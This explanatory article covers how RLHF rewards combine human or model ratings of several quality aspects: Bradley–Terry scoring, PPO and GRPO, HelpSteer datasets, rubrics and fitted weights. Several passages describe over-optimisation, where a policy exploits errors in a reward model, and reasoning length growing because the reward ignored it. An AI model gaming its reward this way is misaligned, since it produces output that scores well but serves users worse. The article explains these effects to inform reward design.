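# Rewards built from human ratings of several aspects of quality: how the weights are set and how they change the trained model

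## From human ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. People compare or rate the model's outputs, developers turn those judgements into a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that its outputs earn a higher reward. Researchers first tried the approach on tasks such as Atari games, and the release of ChatGPT made it widely known. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, now places it within post-training, which is what developers do to a model after its initial training on web text. Post-training also includes training the model to imitate good example answers and, more recently, reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

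A reward is a single number, but the quality of a piece of writing has several aspects. An answer can be correct but irrelevant, or relevant but far too long. Many developers therefore score each aspect separately, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. The weights determine how large a gain in one aspect, such as correctness, makes up for a given loss in another, such as brevity. Training then pushes the model towards text with a high weighted total.

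### The training loop

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early example from OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They started from a model that had already learnt to imitate human-written summaries. For each post they gathered several summaries, some from their models and one by the post's author, and paid labellers to say which of two was better. The dataset they released holds 64,832 of these comparisons for the Reddit posts. Each comparison is an overall judgement, a single verdict that takes all aspects of quality together. Even experts often disagree on such judgements. On a subset of the comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

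Stiennon and colleagues next trained a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score an output. They took a copy of their summariser, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give a higher number to the summary that the labeller had chosen. Then they trained the policy to write summaries that would score higher. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here it is the language model being trained, and each action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's outputs and training on those.

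Human judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learnt only by imitation.

Nobody in this procedure had written down what makes a good summary, so Stiennon and colleagues afterwards asked labellers to rate summaries on a seven-point scale for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality to find out what had improved. The policies trained on feedback scored higher than those trained by imitation on every measure, especially coverage. They also wrote longer summaries, although the researchers had tried to limit the influence of length by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Correcting for length reduced the preference for the feedback-trained policies' summaries over the human-written ones by about 5%.

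So the labellers' judgements already included a trade-off between coverage and brevity, which Stiennon and colleagues themselves call arbitrary. A single reward model encodes that trade-off in its parameters, where it is hard to read or change. Separate scores for each aspect make it explicit.

### From comparisons to scores

How does a pile of "this one is better" verdicts become a number for each output? The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every output has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

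P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another output's reward.

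Developers train the reward model by searching for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the average loss over all comparisons, where the loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the chosen output two points higher, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores the rejected output two points higher, the loss is about 2.13. Because confident mistakes produce large losses, training adjusts the parameters to avoid them.

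Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, but no set of scores can reproduce a pattern in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A comparison also carries little information, since the chosen answer may only be the less wrong of two wrong ones. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a general trade-off in which relative judgments come naturally to people but give the developer less information than absolute ratings, which are harder to collect.

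### Several aspects, one reward

Developers mostly trained early assistants on a single learned score. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for instance, researchers at Anthropic used the output of their preference model (their name for a reward model) directly as the reward. The alternative is to combine several aspect scores, each of which is the number an output receives for one aspect. An aspect score can come from a person, a trained model, or a formula such as a word count.

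The most common rule for combining them is the weighted sum:

R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ... + wK rK

R is the reward, the single number the model is trained to increase. K is the number of aspects. Each r is an output's score on one aspect, so r1 might be its correctness and r2 its relevance. Each w is an aspect's weight, the amount R increases when that aspect's score rises by one point and nothing else changes. The scores vary between outputs, but the weights usually stay fixed throughout training.

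Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in their survey of training methods, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, regard this as a structural limitation of any single reward. To represent correctness, format, fluency, safety and user preference in one number, someone has to reduce them to a weighted sum and tune the weights by hand, and the parts may still pull the policy in conflicting directions. Weighted sums are nevertheless common in large-scale training. The survey's examples include Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model whose developers added a length reward, with an explicit weight, to rewards from answer-checking and from learned reward models.

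An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. A user asks a medical question and the policy writes two answers. Answer A is correct in every detail but rambling and very long. Answer B is short and to the point but contains a mistake. A judge scores both from 1 to 5 on three aspects.

| | Correctness | Relevance | Concision | Reward with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Reward with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
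|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

With equal weights B wins by a full point. With weights that favour correctness A wins by 0.8. The judge's scores are identical in both cases, and so are the answers. If the Bradley–Terry model holds for these rewards, the equal weights amount to a prediction that 73% of people would choose B, and the other weights to a prediction that 69% would choose A. At most one of those predictions can be right, and one could find out which by asking people. (For a patient, the answer people choose and the answer that is better for them may differ, which is a separate problem.)

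### Raising the reward

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-n selection, which doesn't train the model. The model writes n outputs to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In the example, best-of-2 returns B under equal weights and A under the other weightings. Because best-of-n is so simple, it is also handy for testing a reward. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older formula that counts word overlap with a reference summary. As n increased, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected for ROUGE than when they selected for a learned reward.

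Training changes the policy itself, so that a single attempt is more likely to score well. In each algorithm, the policy generates outputs, each output receives a reward, and the update makes the tokens of better-than-expected outputs more probable and those of worse-than-expected outputs less probable. The advantage measures how much better or worse than expected an output is. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of the updates.

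Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Stiennon and colleagues used, gets its expectation from an additional network. This value model estimates, at each token, how much reward is still to come, and the advantage measures how far events beat the estimate. PPO also limits how much any one batch of outputs can change the policy. For each token it takes the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to its old one, and the quantity it maximises is

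min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage and "clip" holds the ratio within ε of 1. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a good token had a probability of 10%. Pushing it up to 12% improves the objective; pushing it further on the same batch brings nothing more.

Clipping restrains each step, but many small steps can still carry the policy a long way. Developers therefore often add a second restraint, the KL penalty. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract from the reward a term that grows as the policy drifts away from it:

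R(total) = R − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y for prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues include the term to discourage the policy from settling on one style of output and to keep its outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. On other kinds of text, a higher reward may go with worse writing, a problem called over-optimisation.

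The penalty also makes the overall size of the weights matter, because doubling every weight has the same effect on this objective as halving β. Lambert notes that many developers who train models to reason have switched the penalty off.

The value model is a burden, since it is typically about as large as the policy and has to learn alongside it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The policy writes a group of outputs to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. The advantage of output i is

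A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the output receives the same advantage. In their own run the DeepSeek team sampled 64 outputs per question and set β to 0.04. They moved the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training objective as a separate term, which keeps it from complicating the advantage.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, only the proportions between the weights matter. Multiplying every weight by ten makes both the numerator and the denominator ten times larger, so the advantages stay the same. The division can also magnify small differences. Two outputs with rewards of 3.0 and 3.1 get the same advantages, minus one and plus one, as two with rewards of 1 and 5. If every output in a group earns the same reward, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Shen and colleagues explain that implementations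 then set the advantage to zero or skip the group, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and only subtracts the mean.

Back to the medical question. Suppose the policy writes two more answers, C with scores of 4, 4 and 3, and D with scores of 2, 2 and 4. GRPO turns the four answers into these advantages:

| | Advantage with equal weights | Advantage with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
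|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −0.63 | +1.02 |
| Answer B | +1.26 | −0.03 |
| Answer C | +0.63 | +0.62 |
| Answer D | −1.26 | −1.61 |

Under equal weights, this update teaches the policy to write more like B, the short answer with the mistake, and less like A. Under the other weights, it teaches the policy to write more like A and barely changes the likelihood of B. The effect on C and D is about the same under both sets of weights. Each update is tiny, but a training run repeats the process over thousands of prompts, so the two policies become increasingly different.

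Both sets of weights in the example are invented, and weights that a developer tunes by hand may be little better justified. One question is whether to derive the weights from people's overall judgements or use a simple default such as equal weights. Another is how the weights change the trained model. Answering the first may not answer the second, because weights that predict human ratings well may still train a policy that writes worse.

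## How each aspect of quality is scored

In the medical example, a judge gave Answer A five points for correctness and one for concision. During training, a policy writes far more answers than people could score by hand, so developers need to score them automatically. They can train a model on people's ratings of each aspect, ask a general language model about each aspect, have a judge model check a list of criteria, or compute a formula. The choice of method also affects what the weights reward, because a weight on "correctness" applies to the score the method produces, which may not match how correct the answer is.

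### Ratings from people

NVIDIA built the best-known public datasets of aspect ratings. For the first, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024), about 200 American contractors rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, the paper's term for aspects. Helpfulness is an overall judgement. Correctness means that the answer includes all the pertinent facts and no errors, and coherence means that it is consistent and clearly expressed. Complexity is intellectual depth, ranging from answers that anyone with basic language skills could write to those that require an expert. Verbosity is the amount of detail. The raters scored each answer on its own, so the work grew in proportion to the number of answers per prompt. Comparing every pair of answers to a prompt would have made it grow with the square of that number.

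HelpSteer relied on one rater per answer. For its 2024 successor, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues engaged about 1,000 annotators through the data-labelling company Scale AI. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average. The team then kept only the three annotations that agreed best, the vendor removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and a last step dropped answers whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. This filtering removed about half of all annotations. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

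To predict the ratings, the team took a large language model and added a layer that outputs five numbers at the end of an answer, one per attribute. Training minimised the squared difference between these numbers and the human ratings. If people gave an answer 3 for correctness and the model predicted 2.2, the error added 0.64 to the loss. According to NVIDIA's description of the larger of the two resulting models, its predictions typically fall between 0 and 4, like the ratings. Each score can therefore be interpreted on its own, unlike a Bradley–Terry score. In the follow-up paper *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) note that a 4 for helpfulness means "perfectly helpful", whereas their best Bradley–Terry model gave the answers in one benchmark scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

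### Questions to a general model

Collecting thousands of ratings is slow, and each new aspect needs a new round. A developer can instead describe the aspect in a prompt and ask a capable general model for a score. G-Eval (2023), for example, prompts GPT-4 to rate summaries on one quality at a time, such as coherence or relevance. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call scoring each quality separately "analytic" and giving a single verdict "holistic".

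How the developer extracts the score from the model turns out to matter a great deal. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put yes-or-no questions about answers to small models and tried three ways of reading off the result. They let the model write its verdict. They also compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

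score = σ(log P(Yes) − log P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 20%, the score is 0.75. The third way was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's internal state. The researchers trained it on verdicts from GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

On science answers, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, asked the same question each time, had a macro-F1 of 0.44 when it wrote its verdicts, 0.45 with the probabilities and 0.84 with the probe. Macro-F1 gives "yes" and "no" equal importance, and a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement with GPT-4o. When Xie and colleagues used the probe's scores as a reward, the policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge with 8 billion parameters that wrote out its verdicts raised the rubric score only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to judge.

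### Checking a rubric

Questions can also become much more specific than "is this answer correct?" A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built one for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. A strong language model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a cheaper model checked 16 answers to each prompt against the list. One version of the reward was

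R = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoided pitfalls. The researchers chose these numbers by hand. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria and one of each other kind, for a total weight of 3.9. An answer that fails only the optional criterion earns 3.6/3.9, or 0.92. One that fails only an essential criterion earns 0.74.

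In another version, the judge received the whole rubric with its labels and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weights easier to control and interpret but potentially brittle. A single rating removes the need to tune weights by hand because the judge makes the trade-offs, but developers can no longer inspect them.

The single-rating version outperformed a policy whose judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, so it may favour a policy trained with rubrics. That bias is a harder way to explain the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, because its questions are multiple-choice.

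How well the trained model performs also depends on the quality of the criteria. In an experiment with HealthBench prompts, policies trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubric-writing model had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it hadn't. Policies trained with rubrics written by people scored 34.8%.

### Formulas

Some aspects need no judge at all. METEOR, a formula from 2005 for evaluating machine translation, measures how far the words of an output overlap with those of a reference text. It first pairs up words that are identical, share a stem or are synonyms. Precision is the share of the output's words that found a partner, and recall is the share of the reference's words that did. In the original version the formula combines them with much more emphasis on recall:

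F = 10 × precision × recall / (recall + 9 × precision)

Word order enters through chunks, which are runs of matched words that appear side by side and in the same order in both texts. Many short chunks mean scrambled order, and reduce the score:

METEOR = F × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³)

A sentence that contradicts the reference can score ten times as high as one that agrees with it. In an imaginary review, the reference sentence is "The proof contains a serious error." The output "The proof contains no serious error" matches five of its six words, in two chunks, and scores 0.81. The output "One step of the argument is badly wrong" matches only "the" and scores 0.08.

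Length is a better subject for a formula. When NVIDIA trained its model Nemotron 3 Nano, as *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes, it compared the lengths of the answers to the same prompt:

length score = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

NVIDIA's team scored the length of each answer relative to its group, giving the shortest answer 1 and the longest 0. The team then subtracted the group's average score, multiplied the result by 0.5 and added it to the reward. For answers of 200, 400 and 600 words, the adjustments are +0.25, 0 and −0.25. Because a short answer may be a bad one, the team gave the shortest answer an additional bonus only when its quality score was near the top of the group.

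### Do raters separate the aspects?

Raters who like an answer may score it higher on every aspect. This tendency, called the halo effect, would make the aspect scores less independent than they appear. HelpSteer2 (Wang et al.) offers some evidence on this, because it reports how well raters agreed and how closely each attribute's score tracked the helpfulness score.

| | Agreement at first | After better guidelines and quality control | After the final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
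|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Agreement here means a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

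Correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.943, so they are nearly interchangeable. Raters who disagreed about one also tended to disagree about the other. When the final filter removed answers on which people disagreed about helpfulness, agreement rose by 0.085 on helpfulness and by 0.078 on correctness, but hardly changed on verbosity.

Neither fact proves a halo effect. Correct answers are more helpful, and a rater who misses a factual error will score both correctness and helpfulness too high. Wang and colleagues attribute the high correlation to the quality of the answers, nearly all of which were coherent, so that their helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. In the original HelpSteer, with answers from a weaker model, the correlation was 0.853. A strong halo effect should also have raised the other attributes' correlations with helpfulness, but the figure for verbosity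 was only 0.06, though verbosity may be less susceptible because calling an answer "verbose" isn't clearly praise. Having different people rate each aspect would help settle the question, but in HelpSteer2 the same annotator gave all five ratings.

Helpfulness and correctness scores nearly always rise and fall together, whatever the cause, so shifting weight between them will barely change which answers score highest.

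### Agreement on vague aspects

Raters agreed much less about coherence and complexity than about correctness. Vague definitions are one likely reason. Wang and colleagues had to clarify whether coherence included consistency with earlier turns of the conversation, and agreement on coherence more than doubled after that and other improvements. But the low kappa for coherence overstates the confusion, because the average rating was 3.64 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer gets close to full marks, even if raters rarely differ by much.

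Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern with yes-or-no criteria. They checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. More of the disagreements were about criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity than about facts or explicit constraints.

The high agreement figures deserve some caution too, since developers often report them after discarding annotators who disagreed with the others and answers that people rated differently. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators also said which of two answers they preferred and how strongly. Agreement on these overall judgements was 0.489 in the raw data and 0.878 after filtering. A reward model trained on the filtered data learns from cases where people agree, but the policy will also write the kinds of answers they disagreed on.

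### What the names refer to

A score can measure something other than what its name suggests, even when raters agree on it perfectly. The problem is easy to see with simple formulas. To check their trained models, Wang and colleagues measured complexity in HelpSteer with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which depends on the length of sentences and words. But they had defined complexity as the expertise needed to write the answer, and a rambling answer about an everyday subject can get a higher grade level than a terse proof. For coherence they used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and had to replace the first model they tried because many of the answers had very high perplexity under it.

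A learned score can also fail to measure the aspect it is named after in ways that are harder to notice. In one HelpSteer2 experiment, Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a policy on a reward that weighted predicted correctness more heavily than helpfulness or coherence. The policy's result on TruthfulQA, which they used to measure correctness, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They suspect that their training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of the test. If so, the drop is as much a reason to doubt TruthfulQA as a measure of correctness as it is to doubt the reward model.

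Good qualities tend to occur together, which makes it hard to test directly whether a score measures the quality it is named after. A "clarity" score may be higher for the clearer of two answers only because that answer is also more accurate. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this, with a benchmark of 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, all three human annotators agreed that one answer satisfies a named principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other doesn't. The two answers may still differ in other respects, however. A stricter test would use pairs that differ widely on one aspect and hardly at all on the rest, so that a reward model couldn't easily choose correctly just by recognising good answers. The HelpSteer2 ratings make it possible to select such pairs for five attributes.

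### What NVIDIA did next

Reward models trained on HelpSteer2's five attributes were state of the art in mid-2024, but NVIDIA soon moved away from this approach. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 and the five-attribute model 92.4, though the five-attribute model did slightly better on the hardest chat questions. A single score was also simpler because it avoided possible conflicts between attributes and the need to find weights for them.

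*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an overall preference between two answers for each of its 40,476 samples, on a scale from −3 to 3, and no attribute ratings. Annotators also marked specific faults, such as missing information or repetition, but the team didn't release those labels at the time.

Later in 2025, *RLBFF* returned to separate qualities, this time as yes-or-no principles. It used a language model to extract them from written comments on answers, and 1,414 distinct principles remained after filtering. Wang and colleagues preferred yes-or-no labels because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and it is even harder to tell a concise answer from a very concise one.

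NVIDIA's recent language models went back and forth on whether to use separate scores in the reward:

| Model | What the judge scores | What enters the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | Helpfulness of each answer, and which of two is better | The helpfulness score, plus the length formula |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | Each principle separately, when there are several, then overall quality | The overall score only |
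| Nemotron 3.5 Super (October 2026) | Each rubric separately | The mean of the rubric scores |

The judge behind the second row, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), could adapt to new principles without retraining, but its separate scores had no direct effect on the policy. Four months later, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the team used the mean of such scores instead of an overall score. NVIDIA gave up the fixed list of five attributes, but its latest reward again combines separate scores, with equal weights.

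### What the list leaves out

A quality that isn't on the list of rated aspects has a weight of zero, so the reward goes up if the policy sacrifices that quality to gain a point on a listed aspect. Only a correlation with a listed aspect, or a restraint such as the KL penalty, protects it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that HelpSteer's attributes were "not exhaustive". A linear regression on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. The other 27% includes noise in the ratings and anything people valued that the four attributes missed. Relevance may be one example. The most common words in the principles that *RLBFF* extracted from people's comments were clarity, accuracy and relevance, and HelpSteer has no separate attribute for relevance.

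A quality left out of the reward can get worse, as happened with Nemotron 3 Nano. Its judge received only the final answer, and the reward at first ignored the length of the reasoning before it. The reasoning grew rapidly during training, even on prompts that needed little of it. After NVIDIA's team added the length scores, verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

A general list can also miss what a particular question demands. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy with the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and containing correct information, all weighted equally. It did worse than the policies trained with prompt-specific rubrics, which the researchers attribute to requirements and common mistakes that the generic list didn't cover. Their explanation is plausible, because a judge can't learn from "contains correct information" which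 drug interaction the answer had to mention. But both the criteria and the weights differed, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap, if any, came from weighting everything equally.

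## Fitting the weights to human judgements

Developers often choose the weights by hand, or make them equal, as NVIDIA did in its latest reward. If they have collected people's overall judgements, they can instead estimate the weights that make the combined score best predict those judgements.

The method needs the aspect scores of both answers in each pair, and a person's choice between them. The choice alone isn't enough, because, as Xie and colleagues point out, a preference for one answer doesn't reveal which criteria it met. Subtracting answer B's scores from answer A's gives one difference, d, for each aspect. With the weighted sum as the score in the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers A is

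P(A preferred to B) = σ(w1 d1 + w2 d2 + ... + wK dK)

This is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. The aspect scores are known, and a computer finds the weights by minimising the same loss that trains a reward model. This fit may have only five or fifteen parameters to adjust, whereas a reward model has billions.

Suppose the fitted weights are 0.8 for correctness and −0.4 for verbosity. Answer A is one point more correct than B and two points less verbose, so the differences are +1 and −2. The combined score is 0.8 × 1 + (−0.4) × (−2) = 1.6, and σ(1.6) is 0.83, so the model predicts that 83% of people would choose A. If A were two points more verbose instead, the combined score would be 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and the prediction would be 50%, because one point of correctness makes up for two points of verbosity under these weights.

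A weight is easiest to interpret when the answers in each pair differ only by one point of correctness. If 69% of people choose the more correct answer, the best-fitting weight for correctness is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.8. Real answers differ on several aspects at once, so the regression must estimate how much each aspect contributed to the choice.

### Origins in spoken dialogue systems

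Researchers who built telephone enquiry systems faced the same problem in the 1990s. Two automated agents gave out Italian train times. One asked callers to confirm what it had heard before continuing, while the other included its guess in the next question. The first agent completed more enquiries successfully, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and nobody could tell which difference mattered more.

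Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed to settle such questions with users' satisfaction ratings. Their performance function has the form

performance = α N(κ) − w1 N(c1) − w2 N(c2) − ...

Here κ measures how often the caller and the system exchanged the right information, corrected for chance. Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. N puts every measure on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A linear regression of the satisfaction ratings on these measures then yields α and the other weights. (Ratings call for linear regression, and choices between two outputs for logistic regression.)

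A function that predicts satisfaction can also serve as a reward, and Walker was using one that way by 1998. In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, Rieser and Lemon (2011) did so for an in-car music player that didn't exist yet. Six people secretly played the machine for 21 users, who carried out tasks in a driving simulator and rated each one afterwards. The researchers estimated a reward function from these data and used it to train a policy on simulated users. With real users, the policy earned almost 18 times as much reward as one that imitated the average human operator, but people rated it only 10% higher on average. The ratings are the better guide, since a ratio of rewards depends on where the scale's zero is set. Rieser and Lemon also tested the reward function on data from real users of the system and found that it still estimated their preferences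 accurately.

Critics of PARADISE objected that a computer often can't tell whether a task succeeded, and that neither theory nor experiment supported adding up the measures. Language models have made it much easier to measure success, but the weighted sum is still an assumption.

### Compositional Preference Models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, applied the method to language models. They asked a model to score each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and relevance, and added the answer's length as a fourteenth. They standardised the scores and used logistic regression to fit the weights to comparisons from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP, sampling 20,000 items from each. The comparisons in HH-RLHF are between an AI assistant's replies, and those in SHP are between replies that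 people wrote on Reddit.

They did this twice, once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model with three billion parameters. As a baseline, they also trained a standard reward model, which started from Flan-T5-XL and learned directly from the same comparisons.

To test a reward, they used it to select the highest-scoring of 16 answers, then had that answer compared with one picked at random from the same 16. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the highest-scoring answer won.

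| Reward | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights, scores from GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Fitted weights, scores from Flan-T5-XL | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard reward model | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Reward model that others had trained on more data | 0.829 | 0.619 |

Claude 2, a language model, judged the answers, which Go and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They asked Claude to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of each answer. All four qualities correspond to features in the fitted reward, so Claude's ratings may favour that reward. The last row of the table also suggests that the standard model did poorly on HH-RLHF largely because it had too little data.

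The weights probably accounted for little of the gain. Flan-T5-XL's helpfulness score alone gave a win rate of 0.707 on HH-RLHF. Using the six most important features raised it to 0.754, and using all fourteen raised it to 0.742, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04. Most of the advantage over the standard model therefore came from asking a language model a direct question about helpfulness. None of these comparisons includes equal weights, so they don't establish whether fitting the weights was better than averaging the scores.

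The evidence on robustness is stronger. Go and colleagues fitted two copies of each reward to separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, used one copy to pick the best of up to 256 answers, and checked whether the other copy also gave the chosen answer a high score. The scores from the two standard reward models diverged as the number of answers grew, because each model had learnt quirks of its own data. The scores from the two rewards with fitted weights stayed much closer together.

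They then tested for over-optimisation. They used an existing reward model as the "gold" standard, a stand-in for what people want, and labelled pairs of answers with it. They fitted each kind of reward to these labels and used it to pick the best of n answers. If a reward is robust, the gold score of the chosen answers should rise with the reward itself as n grows. The rank correlation between the two was 0.926 on HH-RLHF for the fitted reward with Flan-T5-XL's scores and 0.665 for the standard model. On SHP the figures were 0.928 and 0.057. The fitted reward with GPT-3.5's scores did better still, at 0.997 and 0.981, but the researchers could afford to test it only up to n = 16, where over-optimisation is less likely.

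Fourteen weights are too few to fit much of the noise in the data, which probably explains the result. But having few weights doesn't protect against errors in the scores themselves. If Flan-T5-XL gives confident nonsense a high factuality score, any reward built on that score will carry the same error, and reinforcement learning would exploit such errors much more than choosing among 256 answers does.

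In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues refitted the fourteen features with scores from GPT-4 and predicted 68.9% of choices on HH-RLHF and 65.9% on SHP. They also let a language model discover features by itself. As they increased the number of these features from 5 to 50, accuracy on SHP rose from 61.9% to 67.9%, but the win rate of the picks fell from 65.1% to 55%.

### Weights tuned on a benchmark

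In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that did best on the 2,985 tasks of RewardBench. They published the weights for both of their reward models, along with a shorter list for training policies:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter reward model | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| 340-billion-parameter reward model | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
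| Reward for training policies | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | none | none |

The weight on helpfulness fell by more than half between the two reward models, while no other weight changed by more than 0.08. This drop is unsurprising because helpfulness and correctness scores are nearly interchangeable in this dataset.

Verbosity has a negative weight even though its correlation with helpfulness in the human ratings was slightly positive (+0.06). Both can be true because the weight compares answers with the same scores on the other four attributes, while the correlation ignores those scores. When two answers are equally correct and complex, the extra words in the longer one may be padding.

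These weights suit RewardBench, which isn't a sample of what ordinary users prefer. One of its four main categories rewards refusals of unsafe requests, and another covers mathematics and code. Refusals tend to be short, which may help explain why the weight on verbosity is negative. Wang and colleagues also reported their models' accuracy on the same benchmark they had used to tune the weights, so the scores are probably a little too high, though five weights can't overfit 2,985 tasks by much.

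For training, they kept three of the weights for the 70-billion-parameter model and dropped complexity and verbosity. They said this combination best separated chosen from rejected answers on RewardBench prompts. Verbosity therefore reduced the policy's reward only when it lowered the three remaining scores.

### Weights that change with the prompt

A single set of weights applies the same trade-off to a maths problem and a request for comfort. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024 with eight billion parameters, sets its weights separately for each prompt. It scores an answer on 19 aspects, including those of HelpSteer, and a small network reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights that add up to 1. The developers trained this network on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, keeping the aspect scores fixed. The weights are never negative, so they can't penalise verbosity directly. Instead,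 the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each aspect score, chosen to remove the correlation between the adjusted score and verbosity.

In June 2024, ArmoRM scored 90.8 on RewardBench, above NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter reward model (88.8) and below the 340-billion-parameter one (92.0). ArmoRM's training data also differed from NVIDIA's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing weights.

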